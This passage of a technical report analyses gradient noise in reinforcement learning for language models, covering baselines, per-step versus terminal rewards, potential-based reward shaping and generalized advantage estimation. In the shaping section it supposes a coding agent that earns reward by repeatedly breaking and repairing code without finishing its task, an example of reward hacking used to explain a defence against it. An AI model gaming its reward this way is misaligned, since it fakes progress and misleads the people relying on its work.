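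Zeng and colleagues combine the two with a shrinkage baseline, which pulls each prompt's own mean toward the batch mean:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,\bar R_{\text{prompt}} + \lambda\,\bar R_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s^2_\mu + v}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $v$ is the average sampling variance of a prompt's leave-one-out mean, and $s^2_\mu$ is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. Shrinkage should be stronger when the prompt means are noisy and weaker when the prompts differ widely in difficulty. To keep the gradient unbiased, the prompt mean excludes the response whose baseline is being computed, and the batch mean and $\lambda$ come only from the other prompts.

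Suppose half the prompts in a large batch have a success rate of 0.2 and half 0.8. The baselines then have the following mean squared errors as estimates of the true rate:

| Baseline | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| Shrinkage | 0.033 | 0.010 |

With 4 answers, $\lambda$ is 0.37 and shrinkage removes over a third of the leave-one-out mean's error. It reduces the gradient noise by less, because the reward itself varies around the true rate with a variance of 0.16. The noise at a neutral token is proportional to 0.16 plus the baseline's error, so shrinkage lowers it by 9% with 4 answers and by less than 1% with 16. Zeng and colleagues tested the method with 4 answers per question, where it can help most, and it outperformed the leave-one-out mean on several Qwen models.

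Larger groups give better baselines, but at a fixed budget they leave room for fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues give the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient with $n$ prompts and $m$ answers each as

$$\frac{c_1}{n} + \frac{c_2}{nm} + \frac{c_3}{nm(m-1)}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain if the values were known exactly, and $c_3$ is the noise added by estimating them. With the total $nm$ fixed, the best group size is $1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which is 8 if $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$. The ratio changes during training, so Gong, Ye and colleagues re-estimate it periodically. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with fixed group sizes.

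If a good baseline were available without a group, one answer per prompt would be best. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* and check it on OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared one answer to each of $B$ prompts with eight answers to each of $B/8$ prompts, taking the baselines for both from the same separate set of answers. The gradient was consistently noisier with eight answers per prompt.

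Two recent methods try to supply such a baseline. The first, *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), samples one answer per prompt and estimates the prompt's value from the rewards on other prompts in the batch, giving more weight to prompts whose rewards are less noisy. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 256 answers per prompt as the reference, the estimates had 69% less squared error than the batch mean and were also more accurate than group means from 8 answers. However, the method needs a starting estimate for each prompt, which comes from answers sampled before training.

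Choi and colleagues instead train a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the success rate from the model's internal activations. A conventional critic is about as large as the policy and roughly doubles the resources needed for training, while the probe adds almost nothing. The activations include those from the generated reasoning, so using a response's own prediction as its baseline would break the independence condition. The method therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses the prediction from each as the baseline for the other. In tests on models up to GPT-OSS-120B, the probe was often at least as accurate as a separate critic.

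All these methods estimate the value function, so even a perfect estimate can add noise at a decisive step like the one with $q = 0.8$.

### The Optimal Token Baseline

Li and colleagues bring the squared scores back in. Their Optimal Token Baseline for position $t$ is

$$B_t^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \lVert z_j \rVert^2.$$

The weight $W_t$ adds up the squared scores of all tokens so far, so responses with many unlikely tokens count more. In practice, training replaces both averages with sums over the group of responses.

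To avoid a backward pass for every token, Li and colleagues replace the squared score with a quantity that needs only the probabilities the model has already computed:

$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the chosen token and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. In the network's last layer it is proportional to the true squared gradient, because normalization keeps the layer's input at a nearly constant length. For the other layers, proportionality is an assumption. For the step with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the proxy is 0.08 for a success and 1.28 for a failure. The ratio of 16 matches the ratio of the true squared scores, and the resulting baseline is exactly 0.2.

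The exact optimal baseline for a whole response also contains products of scores at different positions, which take too much computation. Li and colleagues instead assume that gradients at different positions point in similar directions, which leads to cumulative weights. As a further approximation, they leave out the tokens after position $t$, so the resulting baseline is optimal only for a simplified problem. In their experiments, the cumulative weights still outperformed weighting by the current token alone.

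The experiments used Qwen models trained on competition mathematics, with and without the ability to run Python code. With groups of 16, the best score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 30.3% without code, against 25.3% for GRPO, and 28.1% with code, against 18.5% for GRPO. Several of the competing methods collapsed during training, so part of the gain comes from being able to train for longer. Weighting whole responses by their total squared score reached 30.1% on the 2025 AIME without code, but did clearly worse on the 2024 AIME.

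With the new baseline, groups of 4 performed about as well as groups of 32 with the same baseline, and used 66% fewer tokens without code and 68% fewer with it. Each update with the smaller groups used an eighth as many responses, so if response lengths were similar, training needed about two and a half times as many updates to reach that performance.

The group version includes each response's own reward and weight, and Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible, on the order of one over the group size. For groups of 4 it can be substantial. On the single step with $q = 0.8$, the expected gradient is 0.53 of the true gradient, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary group mean. At $q = 0.5$ both give 0.75, so the bias also changes how much steps count relative to each other. Over thousands of tokens the weights of different responses should be more alike, which would bring the factor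 closer to 0.75. Leaving each response out of its own baseline would remove the bias.

### Comparing different prefixes

A value function for reasoning steps should depend on the prefix, the text written so far. All answers in a group start from the same prompt, but after a few tokens no two have the same prefix. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that the group mean estimates the value at the prompt and becomes a biased estimate of the value at later tokens.

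On the 10-step chain with a terminal reward, the group mean is about 0.107 at every step. The true value is 0.8 just before the last step if everything so far is correct, and 0 after any error. After an error at step 2, later tokens can't affect the reward, but each still gets an advantage of −0.107 when the group mean is the baseline. The gradient terms from these tokens average to zero over many samples, so they add noise but no bias.

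Parthasarathi and colleagues bound the drop in value from the prompt to a later prefix by the probability that a response has ended by that point. The bound can hold only on average over prefixes. In the chain, for example, no attempt ends early, so the bound is zero, but an error at step 1 lowers the value from 0.107 to 0.

With per-step rewards, training could use the average reward-to-go at the same position across responses as the baseline. Under the rule that gives a reward of 1 for each step up to the first error, the expected reward-to-go at step 5 is 2.95 for a response with no earlier error and 0 for the rest. The average over all responses is 1.21, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. If the average comes only from other responses, it is independent of the action, so the gradient remains unbiased.

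PRIME trains a process reward model alongside the policy and gives every token a reward. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduces a competing method called SPRO, argues that PRIME causes "a significant estimation bias" by pooling rewards from all prefixes into one group, even though each token has a different state. Pooling does bias the advantage estimate, because a pooled average is not the value of any particular prefix, but it does not necessarily bias the gradient. PRIME uses a leave-one-out baseline, which is computed from other responses and so cannot bias the gradient when training subtracts it once from the reward-to-go.

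Pooling does bias the gradient if training subtracts the average from each token's reward before adding up the rewards. The total subtracted then grows with the number of tokens still to come, which can depend on the action. With an average token reward of 0.01, an action that leads to 100 more tokens loses 1 point, and an action that leads to 200 loses 2. Training would favour shorter responses for reasons unrelated to their quality, or longer ones if the average were negative.

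SPRO compares responses only at the same step number, using each response's accumulated process reward up to that step. This controls for position, but the prefixes still differ. Step 5 may set up an equation in one solution and check the answer in another. VinePPO, an earlier method, avoids this mismatch by generating several continuations from each prefix and averaging their rewards, which takes much more computation.

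## The ratio of variance to squared mean, and how many samples an update needs

On a long chain, even the best baseline leaves most of the noise, so training has to average over many trajectories to reduce it. The number needed depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared length of the mean gradient estimate divided by the estimate's variance. Averaging $N$ independent trajectories multiplies the SNR by $N$. The SNR for one step of the chain has an exact formula, and switching between terminal and per-step rewards changes only one quantity in it.

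### How noise reduces the gain from an update

Motwani and colleagues connect the ratio to progress by assuming that the objective $J$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. For any move $u$, a smooth objective satisfies

$$J(\theta + u) \ge J(\theta) + \nabla J \cdot u - \frac{L}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2.$$

Training moves the parameters by a learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient estimate. The estimate is unbiased, so the middle term averages $\eta \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$. The mean squared length of the estimate is its squared mean plus its variance, or $\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 (1 + 1/\mathrm{SNR})$. The expected gain is therefore at least

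$$\eta\, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 \Big[ 1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}}\Big) \Big].$$

Noise does not push the parameters in a wrong direction on average. It makes them travel further, and the penalty for curvature grows with the square of the distance. The best learning rate is $1/[L(1 + 1/\mathrm{SNR})]$, which guarantees a gain of

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2}{2L} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 1/\mathrm{SNR}}.$$

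The first factor is the guaranteed gain with a noiseless gradient. An update keeps half of this gain at a ratio of 1, 90% at a ratio of 9, and about 1% at a ratio of 0.01. To keep a fraction $\beta$, it needs a ratio of at least $\beta/(1-\beta)$.

Making many small updates doesn't remove this sample requirement. Let $\rho$ be the squared mean of a one-trajectory gradient estimate divided by its variance. An update with $N$ trajectories keeps $N\rho/(1+N\rho)$ of the noiseless gain, so matching one noiseless update takes $N + 1/\rho$ trajectories in total, as long as the gradient barely changes in the meantime. Smaller batches reduce $N$ but not $1/\rho$, so any batch size requires at least $1/\rho$ trajectories. A batch of $1/\rho$ trajectories also gives a ratio of 1.

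Motwani and colleagues add that with a terminal reward the noiseless gain shrinks exponentially, because it depends on the squared gradient. This assumes a fixed $L$. If the parameter is the log-odds of getting step $k$ right, every derivative of $J = s\,q\,T$ contains the factor $sT$, so $L$ shrinks too and a larger learning rate is safe. With that larger rate, the noiseless gain is the same fraction of $J$ for a chain of any length. The larger rate doesn't reduce the noise relative to the signal, because it scales both equally.

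### The ratio for one step

Take step $k$ of the chain, with reach probability $s$ and success probability $q$, and let $q$ be its parameter. If an earlier step failed, step $k$ contributes nothing to the gradient. Otherwise its score is $1/q$ when the step is correct and $-1/(1-q)$ when it is wrong. The reward-to-go is the tail return $Y$ after a correct step and 0 after a wrong one. The mean of the gradient estimate is $s\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, and with a baseline $b$ its mean square is

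$$s\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-b)^2]}{q} + \frac{b^2}{1-q}\right].$$

Motwani and colleagues use a constant baseline equal to the average reward-to-go over all trajectories, $b = s\,q\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which GRPO's group mean approximates when the reward is terminal. Substituting it, subtracting the squared mean and dividing gives

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N\, s\, q(1-q)}{r(1-q) + sq\,\big(sq - 3(1-q)\big)}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}{\mathbb{E}[Y]^2}.$$

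(One intermediate line of the printed derivation has $3s$ where it should have $2s$, but the final formula is correct.) The reward affects the ratio only through $r$, which is one plus the relative variance of the tail return.

Motwani and colleagues do not work out the case of the optimal baseline, which gives a simpler result. For histories that reach the step, the mean square above is smallest at $b^* = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The ratio becomes

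$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N\,s}{(1-s) + (r-1)/q}.$$

No baseline can reduce the remaining noise, in which $1-s$ comes from attempts that fail before step $k$ and $(r-1)/q$ comes from the randomness of the steps after step $k$.

With a terminal reward, $Y$ is 1 with probability $T$ and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = \mathbb{E}[Y] = T$, so $r = 1/T$, which grows exponentially with the number of steps left.

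If each step before the first error instead receives a reward of 1, $Y$ becomes 1 plus the number of further correct steps. When every later step succeeds with probability $q$ and many steps remain, $\mathbb{E}[Y] = 1/(1-q)$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = (1+q)/(1-q)^2$, so $r = 1+q$, which stays below 2 however long the chain is. The ratio with the optimal baseline simplifies to $Ns/(2-s)$, which depends on the chain only through the probability of reaching the step.

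Motwani and colleagues prove that $r$ stays bounded if every success probability lies between some fixed $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. A weaker limit holds without that assumption. Let $n$ be the number of steps from step $k$ to the end. $Y$ always lies between 1 and $n$, so $(Y-1)(Y-n)$ is never positive, which gives $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] \le (n+1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y] - n$ and therefore

$$r \le \frac{(n+1)^2}{4n}.$$

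This is about 13 for 50 steps. $r$ grows at most linearly with the number of steps left, whatever the later steps are like. $r$ comes close to the limit when a hard step precedes a long easy stretch. For example, if step 2 of 50 succeeds 1% of the time and all later steps always succeed, $r$ at step 1 is 11.7. This is because, after a correct first step, one attempt in a hundred gets a reward of 50 and the rest get 1.

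### The 50-step chain

The table gives the number of trajectories needed for a ratio of 1 when $q = 0.8$ at every step, with the optimal baseline.

| Step | Reach probability $s$ | $r$, terminal | $r$, per-step | Trajectories, terminal | Trajectories, per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56,000 | 1.80 | 70,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 7,500 | 1.80 | 70,000 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 810 | 1.79 | 70,000 | 140 |
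| 30 | 0.0015 | 87 | 1.74 | 70,000 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 0.00017 | 9.3 | 1.52 | 69,000 | 9,900 |
| 50 | 0.000018 | 1 | 1 | 56,000 | 56,000 |

With a terminal reward, all steps are about equally hard to learn. Early steps are easy to reach, but the reward provides little information about them because so many later steps can fail. The reward is more informative about late steps, but few attempts reach them. Per-step rewards remove the interference from later failures but don't make late steps easier to reach, so their advantage over a terminal reward falls from a factor of 70,000 at the first step to nothing at the last.

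The choice of baseline matters little by comparison. At the first step, the constant baseline raises the per-step figure from 1 to 3.25, and using no baseline raises it to 1.25. The terminal figure is about 70,000 in all three cases. These figures are not realistic batch sizes, because each step in the chain is a single choice between right and wrong. A real step contains many tokens that hardly affect the result, and these add noise under both rewards.

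Late steps come within reach as training improves the earlier ones. Suppose training with per-step rewards raises the first 25 success probabilities to 0.99. The probability of reaching step 26 without an error rises from 0.4% to 78%, and the number of trajectories an update needs at that step falls from about 520 to 1.5. Motwani and colleagues call the steps that have just come within reach the frontier. With a terminal reward, the same improvement would cut the number needed to about 340, but training would first have to achieve that improvement at 70,000 trajectories per update.

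Motwani and colleagues find that, at the frontier, the required batch size grows in proportion to the number of steps $H$. For the chain to succeed with a fixed probability, each step's error rate must fall to roughly $1/H$. With the constant baseline, a step with error rate $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/\varepsilon$ trajectories. For a 50-step chain to succeed half the time, each step must succeed 98.6% of the time, and the last step then needs about 70 trajectories even if every attempt reaches it.

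The baseline causes this growth, because a baseline near 1 turns each rare error into a large update. With the optimal baseline, if later steps are equally reliable, a step that half of all attempts reach needs at most about 3 trajectories for any $H$. Motwani and colleagues' main conclusion, that per-step rewards replace exponential growth with polynomial growth, does not depend on the baseline.

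Per-step rewards also change the objective from the probability of a correct answer to the expected number of correct steps. On this chain, raising any $q_k$ increases both.

### Subproblems that do not form a chain

Many problems have parts that do not depend on each other. Fu and colleagues analyze a graph of $n$ points, such as lemmas or intermediate results. Some points are prerequisites of others, and the policy reaches each point with probability $p$ once it has reached the prerequisites. It makes one attempt at each point, in its own turn. They use the mean divided by the standard deviation, the square root of the ratio used here, and prove the following rates:

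- With a terminal reward for reaching every point, the ratio is proportional to $p^{n/2}$.
- If every turn receives the fraction of points that the whole trajectory reached, it is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, under conditions that limit how strongly the points depend on each other.
- If each turn receives credit only for its own point, it is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[C]/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$, where $C$ is the number of points reached.

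When each turn gets its own credit, the result depends on the relative variance of total progress. For independent subproblems, $C$ concentrates around its mean as $n$ grows, and the ratio grows like $\sqrt{n}$. On a chain, the mean and variance of $C$ both level off, so the ratio stays constant.

The values below are for one trajectory without a baseline, with $p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$, and are converted to the squared ratio. All points share the single parameter $p$. Fu and colleagues compare three estimators, to which this report adds the row for reward-to-go.

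| Credit | Independent subproblems | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.000014 | 0.000014 |
| Partial credit for the whole trajectory | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Reward-to-go | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| Each turn's own reward | 200 | 0.8 |

Partial credit for the whole trajectory already removes the exponential penalty. On the chain, however, it still credits turns after the first error with points earned before that error. Reward-to-go excludes those earlier points from the later turns' credit.

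The turn-level estimator is even less noisy, partly because it leaves out any later points that a turn makes possible. On the chain, this makes it biased: its mean is not the gradient of the expected number of points. When the subproblems are independent, a turn doesn't affect later points, so the estimator reduces the ratio of variance to squared mean by a factor of thousands without any bias.

The theorem also leaves out baselines, which practical methods use. Subtracting the mean reward raises the whole-trajectory figure for independent subproblems from 0.005 to 0.50, and the figure no longer shrinks as $n$ grows. On the chain, the same baseline raises the figure only from 0.040 to 0.066, and it still shrinks. The $n^{-1/2}$ rate is therefore too pessimistic for methods like GRPO when the subproblems are independent.

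Even turn-level credit fails on one type of graph, which Fu and colleagues call a dandelion. It has a stem of points in a line, followed by many leaves that all depend on the last point of the stem. A program that has to compile before any of its tests can pass has roughly this shape. The stem is just long enough that about one attempt in $n$ gets through it. Nearly every attempt collects a few points, while a rare one collects most of the leaves at once. The variance of $C$ grows in proportion to $n$ while its mean stays bounded, so the turn-level ratio falls like $n^{-1/2}$.

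In the squared form, with $p = 0.8$, the dandelion's ratio is 0.42 for 50 points and 0.007 for 5,000 points. A chain's ratio for 50 points is 0.8. The same effect raised $r$ to 11.7 when a hard step preceded an easy stretch. Fu and colleagues show that a condition ruling out such extreme bursts of progress limits the decline to $1/\log n$. Even the dandelion's ratio is far better than that of a terminal reward, which falls exponentially.

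### Limits from the pass rate and the reward variance

Two bounds hold regardless of how a task divides into steps. The first is the pass-rate bound from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, which the first section used to show that plain REINFORCE needs at least $(1-P)/P$ trajectories for a ratio of 1. The paper concludes that learning even the sign of one gradient component, with error probability $\delta$, takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/P$ attempts.

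Every estimate is zero until the first success. Training needs about 210,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success on the 50-step chain.

Under a terminal reward, the ratio stays at about $NP$ even when all $H$ steps share a skill. Sharing makes the mean gradient $H$ times as long, but the standard deviation grows by the same factor, because the reward arrives only when all $H$ steps succeed, so their score terms enter the gradient together and point the same way. The bound therefore rules out the claim by Motwani and colleagues that the ratio is $H$ times as large for a shared skill.

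Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a second bound while studying why agents sometimes drift toward generic reasoning that ignores the task. For a given prompt, with the prompt's mean reward as the baseline,

$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z \rVert^2\big]},$$

where $z$ is the score of the whole trajectory. For a 0/1 reward the variance is $P(1-P)$, so the gradient is small on prompts that the model nearly always solves as well as on those it nearly always fails. On the 50-step chain, the variance of the total reward is 0.000014 with a terminal reward and about 20 with per-step rewards.

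Low reward variance shrinks both the gradient's signal and its sampling noise, so a small gradient isn't necessarily a noisy one. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to other terms in the training objective, including a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied output, neither of which depends on the reward. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from these other terms was about the same in every group. The other terms therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts.

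They also ranked prompts for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reward variance, split them into quarters, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each quarter. Success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% after training on the two high-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% after training on the two low-variance quarters.

High variance doesn't guarantee a useful signal, however. If the reward for a given trajectory is random with variance $\sigma^2$, Wang and colleagues show that the squared ratio is at most $N\,\mathrm{Var}(R)/\sigma^2$. That limit doesn't constrain the ratio for a checker that always gives the same answer the same mark, since $\sigma^2$ is then zero. It matters when the environment or grader is unpredictable. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, choosing high-variance prompts helped when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared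 at 80% and above, where much of the variance came from luck.

### How the premises hold up

The table for the 50-step chain assumes that the model is as reliable at step 50 as at step 1. When Motwani and colleagues linked grade-school problems so that each needed the previous answer, accuracy on pairs was about half of what independent errors would give, and that fraction fell as the chains got longer. For three linked problems, accuracy was 20.07%, compared with the 56.75% that independent errors would give. For five, it was 3.57%, compared with 38.9%.

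The formulas still hold, because they define each $q_k$ as the probability of success given that all earlier steps were correct, but the numbers change. For a chain of five problems, a terminal reward needs about 27 trajectories to reach a ratio of 1, while single-problem accuracy suggests 1.6 trajectories. Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by splitting $q_k$ into the ability to solve one problem and a separate ability to carry results forward, which can weaken as the chain gets longer.

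The argument also assumes that each depth has its own parameters. This has some support, since training on single problems alone raised accuracy on them from 82.79% to 86.80%, but accuracy on pairs only from 35.06% to 37.14%. However, all steps run through the same network, so when they use the same skill, practice on early steps improves late ones that the model has never reached.

When the steps need different skills, sharing parameters can add enough noise to hide the gradient for late steps. With per-step rewards, every attempt produces gradient terms from early steps. Suppose these add noise with a variance of just 0.01 to the parameter for step 50. The mean gradient there is only 0.000018, so a ratio of 1 would take about 31 million trajectories, and the table's 56,000 is optimistic for per-step rewards at the last step. The problem eases as the early steps improve and the model reaches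 step 50 more often. A terminal reward largely avoids it because the gradient terms from failed attempts are zero, or nearly zero with a small baseline.

When successes are rare, random grading errors do much less harm to per-step rewards than to a terminal reward. If each step's reward contains an independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the number of trajectories needed rises from 1 to 2.1 at the first step and from 56,000 to 88,000 at the last. With a terminal reward, if the checker accepts one wrong final answer in a thousand, the first step needs about 20 million trajectories instead of 70,000, because false successes outnumber real ones by 70 to 1. However, a final answer is often easy to check exactly, while a judgement about a step usually isn't. Systematic errors change the mean of the gradient, so more samples don't correct them.

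The chain also rules out recovery, which makes the terminal reward look worse than it is. If the model notices half of its errors and repairs them before they do damage, the 50-step chain succeeds 0.5% of the time instead of 0.0014%, and the number of trajectories needed at the first step falls from 70,000 to about 2,600. The drop is smaller than the success rate alone would suggest, because a mistake that the model can repair has less effect on the outcome. The rule that stops giving reward at the first error would also be wrong for such a model, since it would give no reward for the repair or for any correct work that follows.

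Even with per-step rewards, an update needs many samples for a step that the model almost never gets right. If the first step succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the later ones still succeed 80% of the time, per-step rewards need about 800 trajectories at the first step with the optimal baseline and about 1,800 with a constant baseline. A terminal reward needs 56 million, but the factor $1/q$, where $q$ is the first step's success probability, applies to both kinds of reward.

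Dividing the hard step into smaller ones can help if a grader can check them. Three substeps that each succeed one time in ten are together as hard as the original step, but the first needs only about 5 trajectories. The third still needs as many trajectories as the original step until the first two improve.

Finally, these figures describe one update at the start of training, and a terminal reward becomes more informative as the model improves. Suppose all 50 steps share one success probability, which training raises from 0.8 to 1 in equal increments. The number of trajectories needed for a ratio of 1 averages about 5,700 per update over the run, 8% of the starting figure. Raising the success probability from 0.80 to 0.81 takes half of all the trajectories. By comparison, per-step rewards with reward-to-go need about 5 trajectories per update at the start, even without a baseline.

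## Shaping that keeps the best policy, and what shortening the sum adds

Per-step rewards cut the noise on a long chain, but they can also change what training maximizes. Reward shaping means adding rewards to a task to make it easier to learn, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of it that never changes which policies are best. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add to the reward for each step

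$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the task's discount factor, or 1 if later rewards count in full. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Over a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_N$, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

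because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, shaping lowers the total by $\Phi(s_0)$. The prompt fixes $s_0$, so every policy loses the same amount. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the true gradient.

With other bonuses, an agent can collect reward repeatedly without making progress. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for finishing its task and 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can earn 2 by breaking and repairing the code 20 times, without finishing the task. If the potential is 0.1 times the number of passing tests, a repair still earns 0.1, but breaking the code loses 0.1, so the loop earns nothing. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes the potential as a topography over the states, on which no round trip yields a net gain.

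The loop argument needs adjusting for a language model, because the state contains the whole transcript and never repeats. Let $\Phi$ be the total of all bonuses so far. If the transcript determines the bonuses, $\Phi$ is a function of the state, and each bonus is the change in $\Phi$. Without discounting, even the farmable test bonus therefore has the form $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Whether the bonus preserves the best policy depends only on the value of $\Phi$ at the final state.

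*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change the best policy when the final potential is not zero. In its example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can move to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first move earns $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Omitting the shaping reward on the last move does not help, because a similar difference in potential can arise one step earlier.

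Setting the final potential to zero does help, because the last move then takes back whatever potential the agent has accumulated. An agent that farmed 2 points from tests would lose all 2 at the end. Grześ applies the rule to any state where a trajectory stops, including one where time runs out, so it also covers a response that hits its token limit. (Without discounting, any constant would work as well as zero.)

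### Shaping as a baseline

The same cancellation limits what shaping can do for the gradient estimate. With no discount and a final potential of zero, the shaped reward-to-go from step $t$ is

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \big[r_k + \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is the original reward-to-go minus a function of the state, so that function acts as a baseline. If training subtracts another baseline, the two add up to a single one. So potential-based shaping can't make this estimator less noisy than the best baseline does.

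The shaped rewards can look much more informative than they are. Suppose a three-step chain has a terminal reward and $q = 0.8$, and the potential is the exact value function. A successful attempt gets rewards of 0.128, 0.16 and 0.2, while one that fails at step 2 gets 0.128 and then −0.64. The negative reward identifies the failing step, but the reward-to-go from step 1 is 0.488 for the first attempt and −0.512 for the second, which in both cases is the terminal reward minus 0.512.

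On the 50-step chain with a terminal reward, the first step therefore still needs about 70,000 trajectories for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, whatever the potential. At the last step, using the exact value function as the potential raises the number from 70,000 to about 182,000, because value baselines add noise at a decisive step. If GRPO scores each answer by its total reward, shaping has no effect at all, because it lowers every total in the group by the same $\Phi(s_0)$, which subtracting the group mean removes.

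Wiewiora proved a related equivalence for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$ and chooses actions by comparing them. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts, so they always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between action values picks each action with the same probability for both learners, and shaping does no more for such a learner than changing its initial values would.

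Wiewiora notes that setting Q-learning's initial values too low can make the search for a goal take exponentially long, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic environments. The plain policy gradient has no table of values for the potential to initialize. Q-learning also updates each estimate from one reward plus the estimate for the next state, without waiting for the rest of the trajectory. A policy gradient can be modified to do the same.

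### Shortening the sum

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to shorten the sum. The simpler is to apply a discount factor $\gamma$ even though the task has none. This roughly amounts to ignoring effects that take longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps to appear.

The table shows the effect on a three-step chain with $q = 0.8$ and a reward of 1 for each step up to the first error. The variance is for one trajectory with the best baseline.

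| Discount $\gamma$ | Mean gradient, step 1 | Mean gradient, step 2 | Mean gradient, step 3 | Variance, step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |

The first row gives the true gradient. Discounting removes the noise from steps 2 and 3, but it also removes the credit step 1 should get for making those steps possible. A higher learning rate can't correct this, because the distortion differs between steps. Step 1's gradient falls from 3.8 times step 3's to 1.6 times.

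All the signs stay correct here because a correct step never hurts a later one. In other problems, discounting can make them wrong. If a shortcut earns 1 now and a proper derivation earns 3 one step later, any discount below 1/3 gives the shortcut the higher return. When the reward is terminal, discounting can also remove nearly all of it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 10,000 tokens away has a weight of about $10^{-44}$.

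The second way is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which shapes the rewards before shortening the sum. It uses a critic's estimate $V$ as the potential, so the shaped reward is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and then discounts the shaped rewards by an additional factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the potentials cancel except for one, which acts as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses a single shaped reward. If the critic is exact, that reward equals the advantage on average, and later shaped rewards average zero whatever the action was, so dropping them adds no bias. So $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only through errors in the critic, whereas $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even with an exact critic.

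If the three-step chain now has a terminal reward and $\gamma = 1$, the true gradient at the first step is 0.64, which is also the value after a correct first step. We compare an exact critic with one that estimates this value as 0.8 but is exact everywhere else.

| $\lambda$ | Mean, exact critic | Mean, faulty critic | Variance, either critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.288 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.656 | 0.209 |
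| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0 |

These variances assume the best baseline for each row. GAE's own baseline, the critic's value at the start, would add about 0.8 to 0.9 to each.

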